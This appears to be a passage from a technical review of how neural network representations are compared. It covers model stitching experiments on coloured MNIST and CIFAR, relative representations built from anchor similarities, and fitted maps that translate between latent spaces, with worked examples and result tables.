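These results show that good accuracy does not imply normal activations, but they do not show that the source and the receiver hold different information. For example, doubling every activation would make a layer's output easy to detect as abnormal without removing any information. Testing whether the two networks represent the same things requires an experiment in which the experimenter controls what each network can learn.

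### Colours stitched into a digit classifier

Damian Smith and two colleagues ran that kind of experiment. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, started with MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, and made four coloured versions:

- In the Correlated set, each digit has its own background colour, so either the colour or the shape gives the answer.
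- In the Digit set, the background colour is random and the answer is the digit.
- In the Colour set, the digit is random and the answer is the background colour.
- In the Colour-Only set, there is no digit, and the answer is the colour.

Networks trained on the first three sets classify Correlated images with over 98% accuracy, but they use different features to do it. Smith and colleagues used a Digit network as the receiver and stitched the others into it at five positions in a ResNet-18, training and testing the stitch on Correlated images. At every position, every stitched network was more accurate than the receiver alone, so by the usual standard, a network that classifies by colour is fully compatible with one that classifies by shape.

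Smith and colleagues also tested stitching without digits, because the colour network's activations may still carry some information about shape, even though it never needed it. They took a Colour-Only source and a receiver trained on ordinary greyscale digits, and trained and tested the stitch on plain coloured images, which contain no shape information. The receiver alone was 99.0% accurate on digits. The stitched network was 100% accurate on colours at every position, for example by answering "0" for one colour and "1" for another.

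They then removed the source network too. They drew ten random vectors of the right size, one for each class, and made 6,000 noisy copies of each. A stitch from this clustered noise into a Digit receiver also worked fully.

In another experiment, researchers stitched a network to itself with every label shifted by one, so that an image of a 7 counted as an 8. The stitch again succeeded, especially at later layers. The network must represent a 7 differently from an 8, or it could not tell them apart. A stitch can therefore succeed by turning the representation of one thing into the representation of another.

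Tests on larger networks were less clear-cut. The table gives the accuracy of ResNet-50 networks stitched at six positions, from early to late. Stylized ImageNet alters the textures of ImageNet images, so a network trained on it has to rely on shape, whereas ordinary ImageNet networks rely heavily on texture. In the birdsong row, each of ten kinds of photograph stands for one bird species.

| Source → receiver | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Receiver alone |
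| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet → Stylized | 58.4% | 58.6% | 61.5% | 65.3% | 70.4% | 74.3% | 60.2% |
| Stylized → ImageNet | 10.6% | 11.2% | 17.6% | 30.3% | 45.5% | 49.2% | 76.1% |
| ImageNet → birdsong | 15.4% | 19.0% | 25.0% | 46.2% | 75.6% | 88.4% | 78.0% |
| Clustered noise → ImageNet | 4.8% | 4.1% | 96.6% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 76.1% |

The birdsong result is weaker evidence than it first appears, because the stitched network outperforms the receiver only at the sixth position, where all that remains of the receiver is a linear classifier. A stitch followed by a linear classifier is itself a linear classifier, so success there mainly shows that the source had already solved its own task. The noise result is more troubling because it holds from the third position on, where much of the receiver is still in use.

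### Why well-separated clusters are enough

Smith and colleagues suggest that these stitches work because the source's activations form well-separated clusters, one for each class, whatever information the source used to form them. When they added more noise to the artificial clusters, the clusters began to overlap and accuracy fell.

A little geometry shows why clusters are enough. Suppose the source has two units and its activations for red, green and blue images are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Suppose the receiver's later layers answer "0", "1" and "2" when they get (5, 1), (2, 2) and (0, 4). The affine map

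T(a, b) = (5, 1) + a·(−3, 1) + b·(−5, 3)

sends red to "0", green to "1" and blue to "2". Swapping the targets would give any other assignment of colours to digits. In general, an affine map can send ten points to any ten targets, provided the ten points do not all lie in a space of fewer than nine dimensions. Points in a layer with hundreds of units almost always satisfy this condition. A 1×1 convolution has less freedom because it applies the same map at every position in the grid, but the experiments show that it often has enough.

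Requiring the stitch to be a simple affine map prevents it from recognising digits in raw images. It can still relabel classes that the source network has already separated, for example by assigning a digit to each colour.

Most of these experiments arguably change the question. Bansal and colleagues stitched networks on a task that the receiver could already do, whereas plain coloured images are not part of a digit classifier's task. Smith and colleagues acknowledge this and say that they had to leave the original setting to rule out leaked information, as they did with plain colours. The experiment on Correlated images stays within that setting but allows leaks. A convincing version would use natural images and a source known to ignore their content.

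Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, stitched two networks that relied largely on different cues. They trained the source on CIFAR-10 images with small patterns of coloured pixels added, using a different colour for each class. Without these pixels, the source did only slightly better than chance, so it had learned little about animals or vehicles. The receiver was an ordinary CIFAR-10 network that performed about equally well with and without the pixels. On images containing both the objects and the coloured pixels, the two networks stitched well at deep layers.

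### Matching activations instead of answers

Balogh and Jelasity address this with direct matching, which keeps the stitched activations close to normal. They compared it with other measures on a benchmark by Ding and colleagues, which checks whether a similarity score tracks differences in the accuracy of linear probes. The first part degrades a layer by removing dimensions, and a good score should fall as the probe's accuracy falls. The second part compares all the layers of several networks, and differences due only to the seed should not affect a good score. Across three datasets and two architectures, direct matching scored by accuracy had a rank correlation of at least 0.86 with the probes in every test. The correlation was as low as 0.63 for CKA in the first part and 0.42 for a version of CCA in the second.

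A similarity score does well on this benchmark if it tracks how much task information a layer contains, regardless of where that information came from. A colour network and a shape network with equally accurate probes would count as functionally the same. Athanasiadis and colleagues found that direct matching also gave high similarity at deep layers between the coloured-pixel source and the ordinary receiver. In some other architectures, similarity was low for most of the network but high again near the end.

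Direct matching can also be too strict, since it penalises differences that the receiver's later layers ignore. Athanasiadis and colleagues therefore propose a compromise, functional latent alignment, which compares the activations at the cut and at the layers after it. It chooses the stitch that minimises the average over inputs of

Σₗ Cₗ · ‖hₗ(x) − rₗ(x)‖ / ‖rₗ(x)‖,

where rₗ(x) is the receiver's own activation at layer l, hₗ(x) is the stitched network's activation at the same layer, and the weights Cₗ add up to 1. The sum runs from the cut to the last layer before the classifier. An error that the next layer removes then counts only once, while an error that grows counts again at every later layer. The method uses neither the correct answers nor the receiver's final outputs, so the stitch can't succeed merely by finding some route to the right label.

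Functional latent alignment still failed to expose the coloured-pixel source. In the images used for fitting, the colour of the added pixels always corresponds to the content of the picture. A stitch can therefore learn which colour corresponds to the receiver's activations for cats, and those activations can be normal at every later layer. A stricter match does not help while every image contains both cues.

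### Testing what each network ignores

To separate the cues, Athanasiadis and colleagues generated images that the source cannot tell apart from real ones:

1. Take a training image and start a second image from random noise.
2. Adjust the second image's pixels over 200 steps until the source gives it almost the same activations at the cut as the first.
3. Fit the stitch on the generated images, using the receiver's own responses to those images as the targets.
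4. Test the stitched network on ordinary images.

Suppose the source uses only the added pixels. For a picture of a cat with red pixels, the generated image might contain red pixels surrounded by noise. The source responds to both images in the same way, but the receiver might classify the noise as a frog. The stitch would then learn to connect red with "frog" and fail on real pictures of cats. If the source and the receiver ignored the same differences between images, the receiver would classify the generated image as a cat, and the stitch would also work on real pictures.

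The targets have to come from the receiver. A stitch trained with the original label, "cat", would learn to connect red with "cat" no matter how the receiver responded to the generated image. Athanasiadis and colleagues trained stitches on labels as a control. Similarity measured with these stitches remained high, which shows that the generated images still contained the information the source needed.

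They measured how closely the stitched network's output probabilities agreed with the receiver's. If g and h are the two lists of probabilities for an image, the agreement is g·h / max(g·g, h·h). For example, if the receiver gives 0.9 to "cat" and 0.1 to "dog" and the stitched network gives the reverse, the agreement is 0.18/0.82, or about 0.22.

Four sources were each stitched to the same CIFAR-10 receiver: the receiver itself, a network trained from another seed, one trained with the self-supervised method SimCLR, and the coloured-pixel network. Under the new test, agreement for the coloured-pixel network quickly fell to chance. The other sources ranked as expected, with agreement falling faster for the SimCLR network than for the one from another seed. Agreement fell even for the latter, so two networks that differ only in seed do not ignore exactly the same things.

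The test also largely stopped stitches from learning cues that neither network had used. Athanasiadis and colleagues stitched a source trained on ten ImageNet classes into the CIFAR-10 receiver, using images with coloured pixels that were absent from both networks' training data. To check whether the stitch used these pixels, they swapped the colours between classes and measured how much agreement dropped. With ordinary stitching, agreement dropped for every way of fitting the map, including direct matching. With the generated images, the drop was much smaller and often close to zero.

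They then reconsidered a 2023 result by Balogh and Jelasity, who had found that ordinary networks stitch well with robust ones. Robust networks are trained partly on images with small changes designed to cause mistakes. The new test showed that the two kinds of network differ clearly and that robust networks resemble each other more than ordinary ones do.

Athanasiadis and colleagues point out that no one has an independent standard of functional similarity to check such tests against. They judge theirs by whether it gives the expected ranking in cases where the answer seems obvious. This is reasonable for the coloured-pixel network, because its training determined what it could learn, but there is no comparable check for robust and ordinary networks. One way of fitting the stitch also failed on a larger transformer, where it could not recover the identity map when the source and receiver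 were the same network.

Whether the test is too strict depends on what one wants to know. The generated images can look nothing like photographs, and two networks might respond alike to every natural image but differently to these. Someone who only needs the networks to be interchangeable on photographs could reasonably ignore such differences, but they matter more to someone who wants to know which image properties each network relies on, because properties that occur together in photographs may not occur together in new situations.

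### The same answers from different information

Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, state the difference between these two goals in terms of information. Let X be the input, Y the correct answer, and Z₁ and Z₂ the two representations. They call the representations functionally similar if

I(Z₂; Y | Z₁) = I(Z₁; Y | Z₂) = 0.

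The first term is the information about the answer Y that Z₂ adds to Z₁, and the second is the information that Z₁ adds to Z₂. Representational similarity is the same condition with the input X in place of Y, so each representation must contain all the information about X that the other contains.

Representational similarity is sufficient but not necessary for functional similarity. For example, two networks might both name the colour of an input that is equally likely to be a red circle, a red square, a blue circle or a blue square. The first network stores only the colour, as 1 for red and 0 for blue. The second also stores the shape, in another unit that is 1 for circles and 0 for squares. Stitching works perfectly in both directions. From the second network to the first, the stitch drops the shape unit. From the first to the second, it passes on the colour and sets the shape unit to any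 constant, since the later layers don't use it. The networks are functionally similar, but the first lacks one bit of information about the input that the second has.

If the task changes to naming both colour and shape, a stitch from the first network can be right at most half the time. But if each network's activations could be recovered from the other's, no task that depends only on the input could distinguish them, so representational similarity guarantees functional similarity.

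The example also explains why coloured digits are so hard for stitching. If the only available inputs are red circles and blue squares, colour and shape determine each other. A network that stores only colour then contains the same information about every input as one that stores only shape, so the two meet even the stricter definition. They can be told apart only with inputs that break the correlation, such as a red square or one of Athanasiadis and colleagues' generated images.

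Real stitches can't extract every kind of information, so Almudévar and Ortega also use a restricted quantity called usable information, which includes only what a chosen family of maps can extract. They show that, when the loss is cross-entropy, the stitching penalty equals the usable information about the answer that the receiver's representation adds to the source's. Their proof assumes that the stitched network never does better than the receiver. Bansal and colleagues found stitched networks more accurate than the receiver, as did Smith and colleagues, so the result does not cover every case.

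Functional similarity has two conditions, so testing it requires two stitches, one in each direction. Almudévar and Ortega compared all the layers of many image classifiers on five datasets and often found large differences between the two directions. They suggest scoring a pair of layers by the worse of the two results. This would lower the scores of the distant layers in Hernandez and colleagues' experiment, where stitching from late to early worked but stitching from early to late did not.

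Measured similarity also depends on the difficulty of the task. Almudévar and Ortega tested the same representations on CIFAR-100's 100 classes and on the 20 broader groups those classes form. With rare exceptions, pairs of layers were at least as similar on the 20 groups as on the 100 classes. Two networks may both classify an image as a flower even if one has lost the information needed to tell a rose from a tulip.

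### What a low penalty does license

A low penalty shows that, on the inputs tested, the source's activations contain enough information for the receiver's later layers to do the task after a simple map. The result covers only that task and stitching from source to receiver, and it holds even if the activations are abnormal for the receiver or depend on different cues from the receiver's own. That is enough for someone who wants to build a working network out of existing parts.

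The claim is stronger if an untrained source fails at the same layer, as in Bansal and colleagues' control. Comparing the stitched network with a linear probe on the source's activations also helps. If the probe is just as accurate, the classes were already linearly separable in the source, and the receiver may have done little more than relabel them. If the stitched network is much more accurate, the receiver's remaining layers are using the source's activations in a way that class clusters alone would not explain. Low penalties at middle layers, where classes are usually still mixed together, are therefore better evidence for the Anna Karenina picture than low penalties near the output.

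A low penalty with direct matching also supports the claim that a simple map can approximately reproduce the receiver's own activations on inputs like those tested. Showing that both networks rely on the same properties of the input requires testing them on inputs where properties that usually occur together do not.

A high penalty is harder to interpret. Balogh and Jelasity argue that a failure of task loss matching is still evidence of dissimilarity, but training may have failed to find a good map, as it first did for Mai and colleagues.

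## Relative representations: describing inputs by their similarity to anchors

Each stitch must be fitted and connects one pair of networks in one direction, so connecting ten networks to each other in both directions would take 90 stitches. Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative Representations Enable Zero-Shot Latent Space Communication*, proposed describing inputs without depending on any network's coordinates. They replace an input's coordinates with its similarities to a fixed list of reference inputs, called anchors. If the same inputs resemble each other in every network, each input's similarities to the anchors will be nearly the same across networks, and no map between the networks is needed.

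### The formula

Let e(x) be the activation vector that a network gives to input x, and let a₁, …, a_K be the anchors. The relative representation of x is the list

r(x) = (cos(e(x), e(a₁)), …, cos(e(x), e(a_K))),

where the cosine similarity of two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths:

cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖).

A relative representation describes an input by a list of its similarities to a set of anchor inputs, with one entry per anchor. Each entry is the cosine of the angle between the network's activation vectors for the input and the anchor. It is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite vectors. Each network computes its own activations for the anchors. With 300 anchors, a layer of 384 units and a layer of 768 units both give lists of 300 numbers.

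Suppose a network maps an input x to (3, 4) and two anchors to (1, 0) and (0, 1). The vector (3, 4) has length 5, so the relative representation of x is (3/5, 4/5) = (0.6, 0.8). Now rotate all three vectors by 90 degrees counterclockwise. The input moves to (−4, 3) and the anchors to (0, 1) and (−1, 0). The dot products are still 3 and 4 and the lengths are still 5 and 1, so the relative representation is still (0.6, 0.8).

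The same holds for any rotation or reflection Q, because QᵀQ is the identity and so (Qu)·(Qv) = uᵀQᵀQv = u·v. Multiplying every vector by a positive number c multiplies both the dot product and the product of the lengths by c², so the factors cancel. Two networks whose latent spaces differ only by a rotation, a reflection and a change of scale therefore produce the same list for a given input.

Shifting the latent space does change the list. If we add (1, 0) to all three vectors in the example, the input becomes (4, 4), the anchors become (2, 0) and (1, 1), and the list becomes (0.71, 1). This happens because cosine similarity measures angles from the origin, and a shift moves the points relative to it. Moschella and colleagues accept this limitation because networks commonly contain normalisation steps that centre their activations. Stretching a single axis also changes the list. Multiplying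 every first coordinate by 10 turns (3, 4) into (30, 4) and the list into (0.99, 0.13). Agreement between relative representations is therefore a stricter standard than stitching with an affine map, which can undo both changes.

Relative representations lose the length of a vector because cosine similarity ignores it, so (3, 4) and (6, 8) have the same list of similarities. Svendsen, Jakobsen and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Relative Representations with Learned Anchors and Whitened Inner Products*, point out that length can carry useful information, such as the network's confidence that a feature is present. Using too few anchors also loses information about direction. With (1, 0) as the only anchor, (3, 4) and (3, −4) both have a similarity of 0.6. If the anchors' vectors span the whole latent space, the list determines the direction of the input's vector exactly.

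### The assumption that angles survive retraining

Relative representations are useful only if the angles between activations are similar across separately trained networks. Moschella and colleagues assume that changing the seed, the order of the data or other incidental settings transforms the latent space but preserves these angles.

They based this on experiments with autoencoders, which compress an input into a short list of numbers and then reconstruct the input from it. They trained the same autoencoder on handwritten digits several times, using a two-dimensional latent space so they could plot it directly. The plots looked like rotated or reflected copies of one another, with roughly the same distances between points. Autoencoders with larger latent spaces gave a similar result.

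This has been observed in particular networks, but the algebra of neural networks doesn't guarantee it. For instance, rescaling individual ReLU units changes the angles, and the pairs of networks that Theiss and colleagues constructed compute the same function but would have different relative representations. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (Maiorca, 2026) also reports later experiments in which no single type of transformation related all the latent spaces tested.

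### Choosing the anchors

Every network must use corresponding anchors in the same order. The simplest choice is to use the same inputs as anchors for every network, usually drawn at random from the training data. For a classification task, Moschella and colleagues recommend including anchors from every class.

Two networks may not accept the same inputs. An English language model and a Japanese one need different text, and an image model can't process captions. In these cases one can use parallel anchors, which are pairs of items with the same meaning, one for each network. The first anchor might be an English product review for the English model and its translation for the Japanese model. Only the anchors have to come in pairs, so the other inputs don't need translations.

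Out-of-domain anchors come from a different source than the inputs being described. For example, one can describe product reviews by their similarity to sentences from Wikipedia. The encoder (the part of a network that turns inputs into activations) must represent the anchors sensibly, but the anchors don't have to resemble the reviews.

Moschella and colleagues tested four ways of choosing anchors on word embeddings: picking them at random, spreading them as far apart as possible, taking points near the centres of clusters, and using the most frequent words. The results were mostly similar, though the most frequent words did worst. The number of anchors can matter more than the method of choosing them. With a frozen image transformer, classification accuracy rose steadily as they added anchors.

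### Comparing two models of English words

The first test used FastText and Word2Vec, two models that assign a vector to each English word. Their makers trained them on different text, so the vectors have unrelated coordinates. Moschella and colleagues took about 20,000 words that both models contain, drew 300 of them as anchors, and computed each word's relative representation in both models. They then compared the two models in three ways:

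- Neighbour overlap takes a word's ten nearest neighbours in each model and divides the number of words on both lists by the number on either.
- Reciprocal rank looks up a word's vector from one model among the vectors of the other. It is 1 if the same word comes first, 1/2 if it comes second, and so on.
- Cosine similarity compares the word's two vectors directly.

The ranges cover the two directions of comparison, from FastText to Word2Vec and back.

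| Measure | Original coordinates | Relative representations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neighbour overlap | 0.00 | 0.34–0.39 |
| Reciprocal rank | 0.00 | 0.94–0.98 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.01 | 0.86 |

An overlap of 0.34 means that about five of a word's ten neighbours are the same in both models, although the score seems low for models this similar. The reciprocal rank shows that a word's closest match in the other model is nearly always the word itself. The near-zero scores in the original coordinates confirm that the models need to be aligned somehow, but they don't show that relative representations are the best way to do it.

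The list also keeps much of the structure within each model. Maiorca reports that the similarities between pairs of words before and after the conversion correlate at 0.79 for FastText and 0.78 for Word2Vec.

Moschella and colleagues got weaker results from a similar test on images, which compared two image transformers, ViT-base and ViT-small, on CIFAR-10 with 500 anchors. The average cosine similarity between an image's two lists was 0.97, higher than for words, but the neighbour overlap was only 0.11 and the reciprocal rank about 0.3. Other images often ranked above the correct one, so their lists must have been even more similar. Two relative representations can therefore have a high cosine similarity simply because all the lists are alike.

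### Similarity to a good model

The Anna Karenina picture predicts that successful networks resemble one another more than unsuccessful ones do. Moschella and colleagues tested a similar prediction on Cora, a collection of scientific papers linked by citations, where models classify each paper into one of seven classes. They trained an accurate reference model and then about 2,000 others, varying the seed, number of layers, training length, optimiser and several other settings. They converted all the models' representations to relative ones using the same 300 anchors.

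The more accurate models tended to have relative representations closer to the reference model's. Accuracy and similarity were also correlated during training, at 0.955 on average, excluding models whose best accuracy was below 50%. Computing the similarity requires no labels, so it could help evaluate a model when labelled data are scarce, provided a good reference model exists.

Part of this correlation may reflect how long each model trained. The reference model trained for 500 passes through the data, and the others for 10, 30 or 50. A model that has barely begun to learn will be inaccurate and unlike a fully trained one. The experiment therefore supports the claim that models become more alike as they learn the task, but it is weaker evidence about fully trained models that differ in quality.

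### Attaching a new encoder without training

Zero-shot stitching joins parts of two networks without training anything for that particular pair. Moschella and colleagues use an encoder and a decoder, which is the part that turns a representation into an answer or a reconstructed image. The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose the anchors and compute their activations with the first encoder.
2. Use these to compute the relative representation of every training input.
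3. Train a decoder on the relative representations.
4. Compute the anchors' activations with a second encoder, and use them to compute relative representations of new inputs.
5. Give these to the decoder, with all its weights unchanged.

The decoder does require training, but only once. It can then work with any encoder that has corresponding anchors.

Training with relative representations lowers performance only slightly on most of the tasks tested. On CIFAR-10, networks trained this way had an F1 score of 87.7 out of 100, compared with 87.9 for otherwise similar networks that used ordinary coordinates. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, they scored 66.7, compared with 68.9. F1 combines the share of a classifier's answers for a class that are right with the share of the class's members that it finds.

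To test stitching across seeds, Moschella and colleagues trained autoencoders five times on each of four image datasets and combined the encoder from one run with the decoder from another. They did the same with variational autoencoders, which add randomness and a penalty that keeps the latent space orderly. The table gives the average reconstruction error (mean squared error, in thousandths).

| Model | Ordinary, intact | Ordinary, stitched | Relative, intact | Relative, stitched |
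| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Autoencoder | 1.6 | 100.6 | 2.8 | 8.2 |
| Variational autoencoder | 2.8 | 91.3 | 5.2 | 15.0 |

Maiorca calculates that relative representations reduced the stitched models' error by a factor of 5 to 35, depending on the image collection. Moschella and colleagues had described the improvement as up to two orders of magnitude. Stitching still roughly triples the error of the intact relative models, so the angles are very similar between two runs but not identical.

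### Stitching across languages

Moschella and colleagues tested relative representations on language models that had each learned a different language. They trained a classifier to tell positive Amazon reviews from negative ones, using English reviews and an English encoder, and then attached Spanish, French and Japanese encoders to it. The parallel anchors were either reviews translated with Google Translate or 768 matching Wikipedia sentences, which come from a different domain than the reviews. The table gives the English classifier's F1 scores.

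| Encoder | Ordinary coordinates | Relative, translated reviews | Relative, Wikipedia sentences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 91.5 | 90.1 | 90.5 |
| Spanish | 43.7 | 82.8 | 78.5 |
| French | 54.4 | 78.5 | 70.4 |
| Japanese | 48.7 | 65.7 | 66.3 |

On the three new languages, the classifier does about as well as guessing with ordinary coordinates and much better with relative representations, even though it was not trained on labelled reviews in any of those languages. The Wikipedia anchors work nearly as well as the translated reviews for Spanish and slightly better than them for Japanese.

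An encoder trained on many languages is a stronger alternative to relative representations than ordinary coordinates are. On the harder task of predicting one to five stars, an English classifier on top of the multilingual model XLM-R scored 59.6 on Spanish reviews and 58.0 on Japanese ones, while relative representations with separate encoders and translated anchors scored 51.7 and 37.3. Relative representations are most useful when the models already exist and no jointly trained encoder is available.

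### Stitching across architectures

Different architectures can have latent spaces of different sizes, so a decoder trained for one encoder often can't accept another's output. Relative representations remove this obstacle. Moschella and colleagues used four image encoders: the convolutional network RexNet and three vision transformers. They trained a decoder for each encoder and tested it with the other three. The tasks were to sort CIFAR-100 images into 20 broad groups and ImageNet images into 1,000 classes. All scores in the table use relative representations.

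| Encoder used to train the decoder | CIFAR-100, same encoder | CIFAR-100, other encoders | ImageNet, same encoder | ImageNet, other encoders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RexNet | 80.2 | 53.3–59.8 | 72.6 | 37.4–43.8 |
| ViT-base | 91.9 | 76.8–84.3 | 78.9 | 30.8–48.3 |
| ViT with ResNet-50 layers | 90.8 | 79.8–84.7 | 81.9 | 53.5–62.2 |
| ViT-small | 88.9 | 75.4–81.2 | 76.4 | 37.6–50.1 |

Every stitched combination did far better than chance, which is about 5% for 20 equally common groups and 0.1% for 1,000 classes. But scores fell substantially, especially on ImageNet, where many decoders lost more than a third of their score. With 1,000 classes to distinguish, small differences between the lists are more likely to cause errors.

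On CIFAR-100, the decoder trained with RexNet lost the most. RexNet was the only encoder with more dimensions than there were anchors, and Moschella and colleagues suggest that the number of anchors was partly responsible.

Text encoders gave similar results. On TREC, a collection of questions sorted by type, stitched combinations of BERT, ELECTRA and RoBERTa models averaged 75.9 with relative representations and 21.5 with ordinary coordinates, while intact models averaged 88.1. On DBpedia, which has 14 topics, the stitched average was 80.5, but the standard deviation was 21 points, so some combinations must have done very badly.

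Svendsen and colleagues repeated the method with 300 random anchors as a baseline for their own variant. On the 20 groups of CIFAR-100, scores ranged from 53 to 82 with a new encoder and from 77 to 92 with the original one. For sentiment in different languages, they ranged from 67 to 76 with a new encoder and from 88 to 92 with the original. The method thus worked for an independent group, but it lost a good deal of accuracy. The group attributes the loss to random anchors, which can duplicate one another, and to cosine similarity, which changes when representations are shifted or stretched unevenly.

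### Images and captions without a decoder

Parallel anchors can also connect images to text. *ASIF* (Norelli, Fumero and colleagues, 2022) used frozen image and text encoders that had been trained separately, with 1.6 million captioned images as anchors. An image's list contains its similarities to the anchor images, and a caption's list contains its similarities to the anchor captions. Similar images tend to have similar captions, so an image and a suitable caption should get similar lists.

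To classify an image, Norelli and colleagues write one candidate caption for each class and choose the caption whose list of similarities to the anchors is closest to the image's. This requires no decoder. They keep only the 800 largest entries in each list, because millions of weak similarities would otherwise outweigh the few strong ones, and raise those entries to the eighth power to give the closest anchors more weight.

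This method classified 60.9% of ImageNet test images correctly when it used an image encoder trained on labelled images. CLIP, a pair of encoders trained together on 400 million captioned images, reached 68.6%, and a version of CLIP trained on 15 million captioned images reached 31.3%. Comparing every input with 1.6 million anchors takes extra memory and computation, but the anchors are easy to edit. If someone withdraws permission to use a picture, deleting its entry removes its effect as an anchor.

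Researchers have since applied relative representations to other kinds of models. *ReLATE* (2026) lists work that combines next-word predictions from different language models and work that recombines the visual encoders and decision-making parts of reinforcement learning agents.

### How this differs from a trained stitch

Unlike a trained stitch, relative representations put every network's activations into a new space that no existing layer was trained on. If we insert them halfway through a trained language model, we can't expect its later layers to work. The decoder has to be trained on relative representations first.

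In return, adding a network takes little work. Maiorca notes that the number of conversions grows in proportion to the number of networks, whereas the number of stitching maps between pairs grows with the square of that number. Ten networks need ten conversions instead of 90 stitching maps, and an eleventh needs only one more conversion.

Relative representations don't require fitting a stitch, but they still require anchors, a set of corresponding inputs for which both networks' activations are available. Direct matching uses the same kind of data to fit a stitch. The term "zero-shot" can therefore make relative representations sound less dependent on data than they are.

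Success with relative representations is in one respect more informative than success with a fitted map. Relative representations have no adjustable map that could learn to turn colours into digits, so they can succeed only if the networks' similarities to the anchors already agree.

Even so, the networks may rely on different properties of the input. In the coloured digits of Smith and colleagues, each digit has its own background colour. Suppose one network recognises only the colour and another only the shape, and each represents the ten classes as ten directions at right angles to one another. With one anchor from each class, an ordinary 3 has a similarity of 1 to the anchor for 3 and 0 to the rest in both networks, so a decoder trained with the colour network would work perfectly with the shape network. But if a 3 had the background colour of a 5, the shape network would match it to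 the anchor for 3 and the colour network would match it to the anchor for 5.

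## Translating latent spaces when angles are not preserved

Relative representations carry over from one network to another only if both networks have the same angles between inputs and anchors. Take the input (3, 4) and the anchors (1, 0) and (0, 1), which give the list (0.6, 0.8). Suppose a second network's latent space is a sheared copy of this one, with every point (x, y) moved to (x + y, y). The input is now at (7, 4) and the anchors are at (1, 0) and (1, 1), so the similarities become

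7/√65 ≈ 0.87 and 11/√130 ≈ 0.96.

The shear destroys no information, because the map from (x, y) to (x − y, y) undoes it, and a stitching layer could learn that map. But a decoder trained on the first network's lists has no basis for decoding (0.87, 0.96), because no input to that network could have produced this list. In the first network the squares of the two similarities always add up to 1, and here they add up to about 1.68.

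### Why real latent spaces are not rotated copies

Svendsen and colleagues cite work showing that transformer activations tend to vary far more along some directions than others and often lie in a narrow cone. Cosine similarity then depends mostly on the few directions with the most variation, and the angles change if another network's activations vary most along different ones.

Shifting the activations off-centre also changes the angles between them, and can put some inputs close to the origin, where small errors change their direction a lot. Adding (0, 0.1) to the vector (0.1, 0) turns it by 45 degrees, but adding it to (10, 0) turns that vector by about half a degree. Cosine similarity also discards vector lengths, which can carry information.

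Cannistraci, Moschella and colleagues (2023), in *From Bricks to Bridges*, tested whether any single kind of transformation relates separately trained networks. They trained several types of image autoencoder from five seeds each, described every input by its similarity to anchors, and measured how well the descriptions agreed across seeds. They repeated this with several similarity functions, each unaffected by different transformations. The function with the best agreement changed with the architecture and the dataset, and the same happened with pretrained image and text models. This contradicts the assumption that retraining mainly rotates and rescales a latent space.

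### Combining several similarity functions

If nobody knows in advance which transformation separates two networks, one option is to use several similarity functions at once. Cannistraci and colleagues combine cosine similarity with three distances:

- Euclidean distance, the ordinary straight-line distance, ignores shifts and rotations but not changes of scale.
- Manhattan distance adds up the differences between coordinates. It ignores shifts and reorderings of the coordinates but not rotations in general.
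- Chebyshev distance takes only the largest difference between coordinates, and ignores the same changes as Manhattan distance.

Each similarity function gives its own list of similarities to the anchors. Each list goes through its own small network with one linear layer, and the decoder receives the sum of the outputs. These networks are trained together with the decoder and stay fixed when a new encoder replaces the old one.

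The combination helped most on Cora, a collection of linked scientific papers. Across seeds, stitched networks reached 77% accuracy with all four functions and 53% with cosine similarity alone. For five pretrained image encoders on CIFAR-100, the gain over cosine similarity ranged from 0 to 6 percentage points. In some tests the combination did worse than cosine similarity. With RexNet on CIFAR-10, for example, the combination reached 75% and cosine similarity reached 79%.

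None of the four functions is invariant to a shear. In the example above, the Euclidean distance from the input to the first anchor rises from about 4.5 to 7.2, the Manhattan distance from 6 to 10, and the Chebyshev distance from 4 to 6. Combining the functions lets the decoder use whichever changes least, but it can't restore a quantity that all of them distort.

Cannistraci and colleagues also replaced the sum with an attention layer, which learns how much weight to give each list, and connected RexNet to a decoder trained with a vision transformer. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 was only 17%. Fine-tuning just the attention layer for this pair raised it to 75%, while fine-tuning the classifier instead raised it to 52%. The lists therefore contained enough information for the task, but finding the right weights required training on this pair, so the stitching was no longer zero-shot.

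### Fitting a map on the anchors

Anchors can also serve as data for fitting a map straight from one latent space to the other. This is direct matching with few examples, and the receiver's original decoder can stay as it is. Maiorca, Moschella and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Space Translation via Semantic Alignment*, proceed as follows:

1. Pad the smaller latent space with zeros if the two differ in size.
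2. Shift and rescale each coordinate so that its mean over the anchors is 0 and its variance is 1.
3. Fit a map from the source's anchors to the receiver's anchors.
4. Apply the map to new inputs, and undo the receiver's shift and rescaling.

"Latent Space Translation via Semantic Alignment" compares several families of maps. The broadest is affine, fitted by gradient descent. Linear maps omit the added constant and have an exact least-squares solution. The narrowest family contains only rotations and reflections. If the rows of A and B are the anchors' activations in the two networks, the best map in this family is Q = UVᵀ, where UΣVᵀ is the singular value decomposition of AᵀB. Procrustes distance uses the same Q.

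The table gives average accuracy over pairs of pretrained encoders, each with a linear classifier trained on another encoder's activations.

| Dataset | Intact | Relative representations | Affine | Linear | Rotation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 95% | 80% | 92% | 88% | 93% |
| CIFAR-100, 100 classes | 76% | 30% | 68% | 62% | 71% |
| MNIST | 96% | 50% | 94% | 89% | 91% |
| TREC | 87% | 36% | 82% | 74% | 79% |
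| DBpedia | 78% | 16% | 66% | 62% | 66% |

Fitted maps come much closer to the intact models than relative representations do. The decoders may explain part of the gap, since Moschella and colleagues used more flexible ones and reported better results for relative representations.

The rotation beats the least-squares linear map because there were only about as many anchors as dimensions. Every rotation is a linear map, so the least-squares map fits the anchors at least as well. But with 768 anchors and 768 dimensions, it has 589,824 free weights and can usually reproduce every anchor exactly, including quirks that don't carry over to new inputs. A rotation has about half as many free parameters and can't magnify an error.

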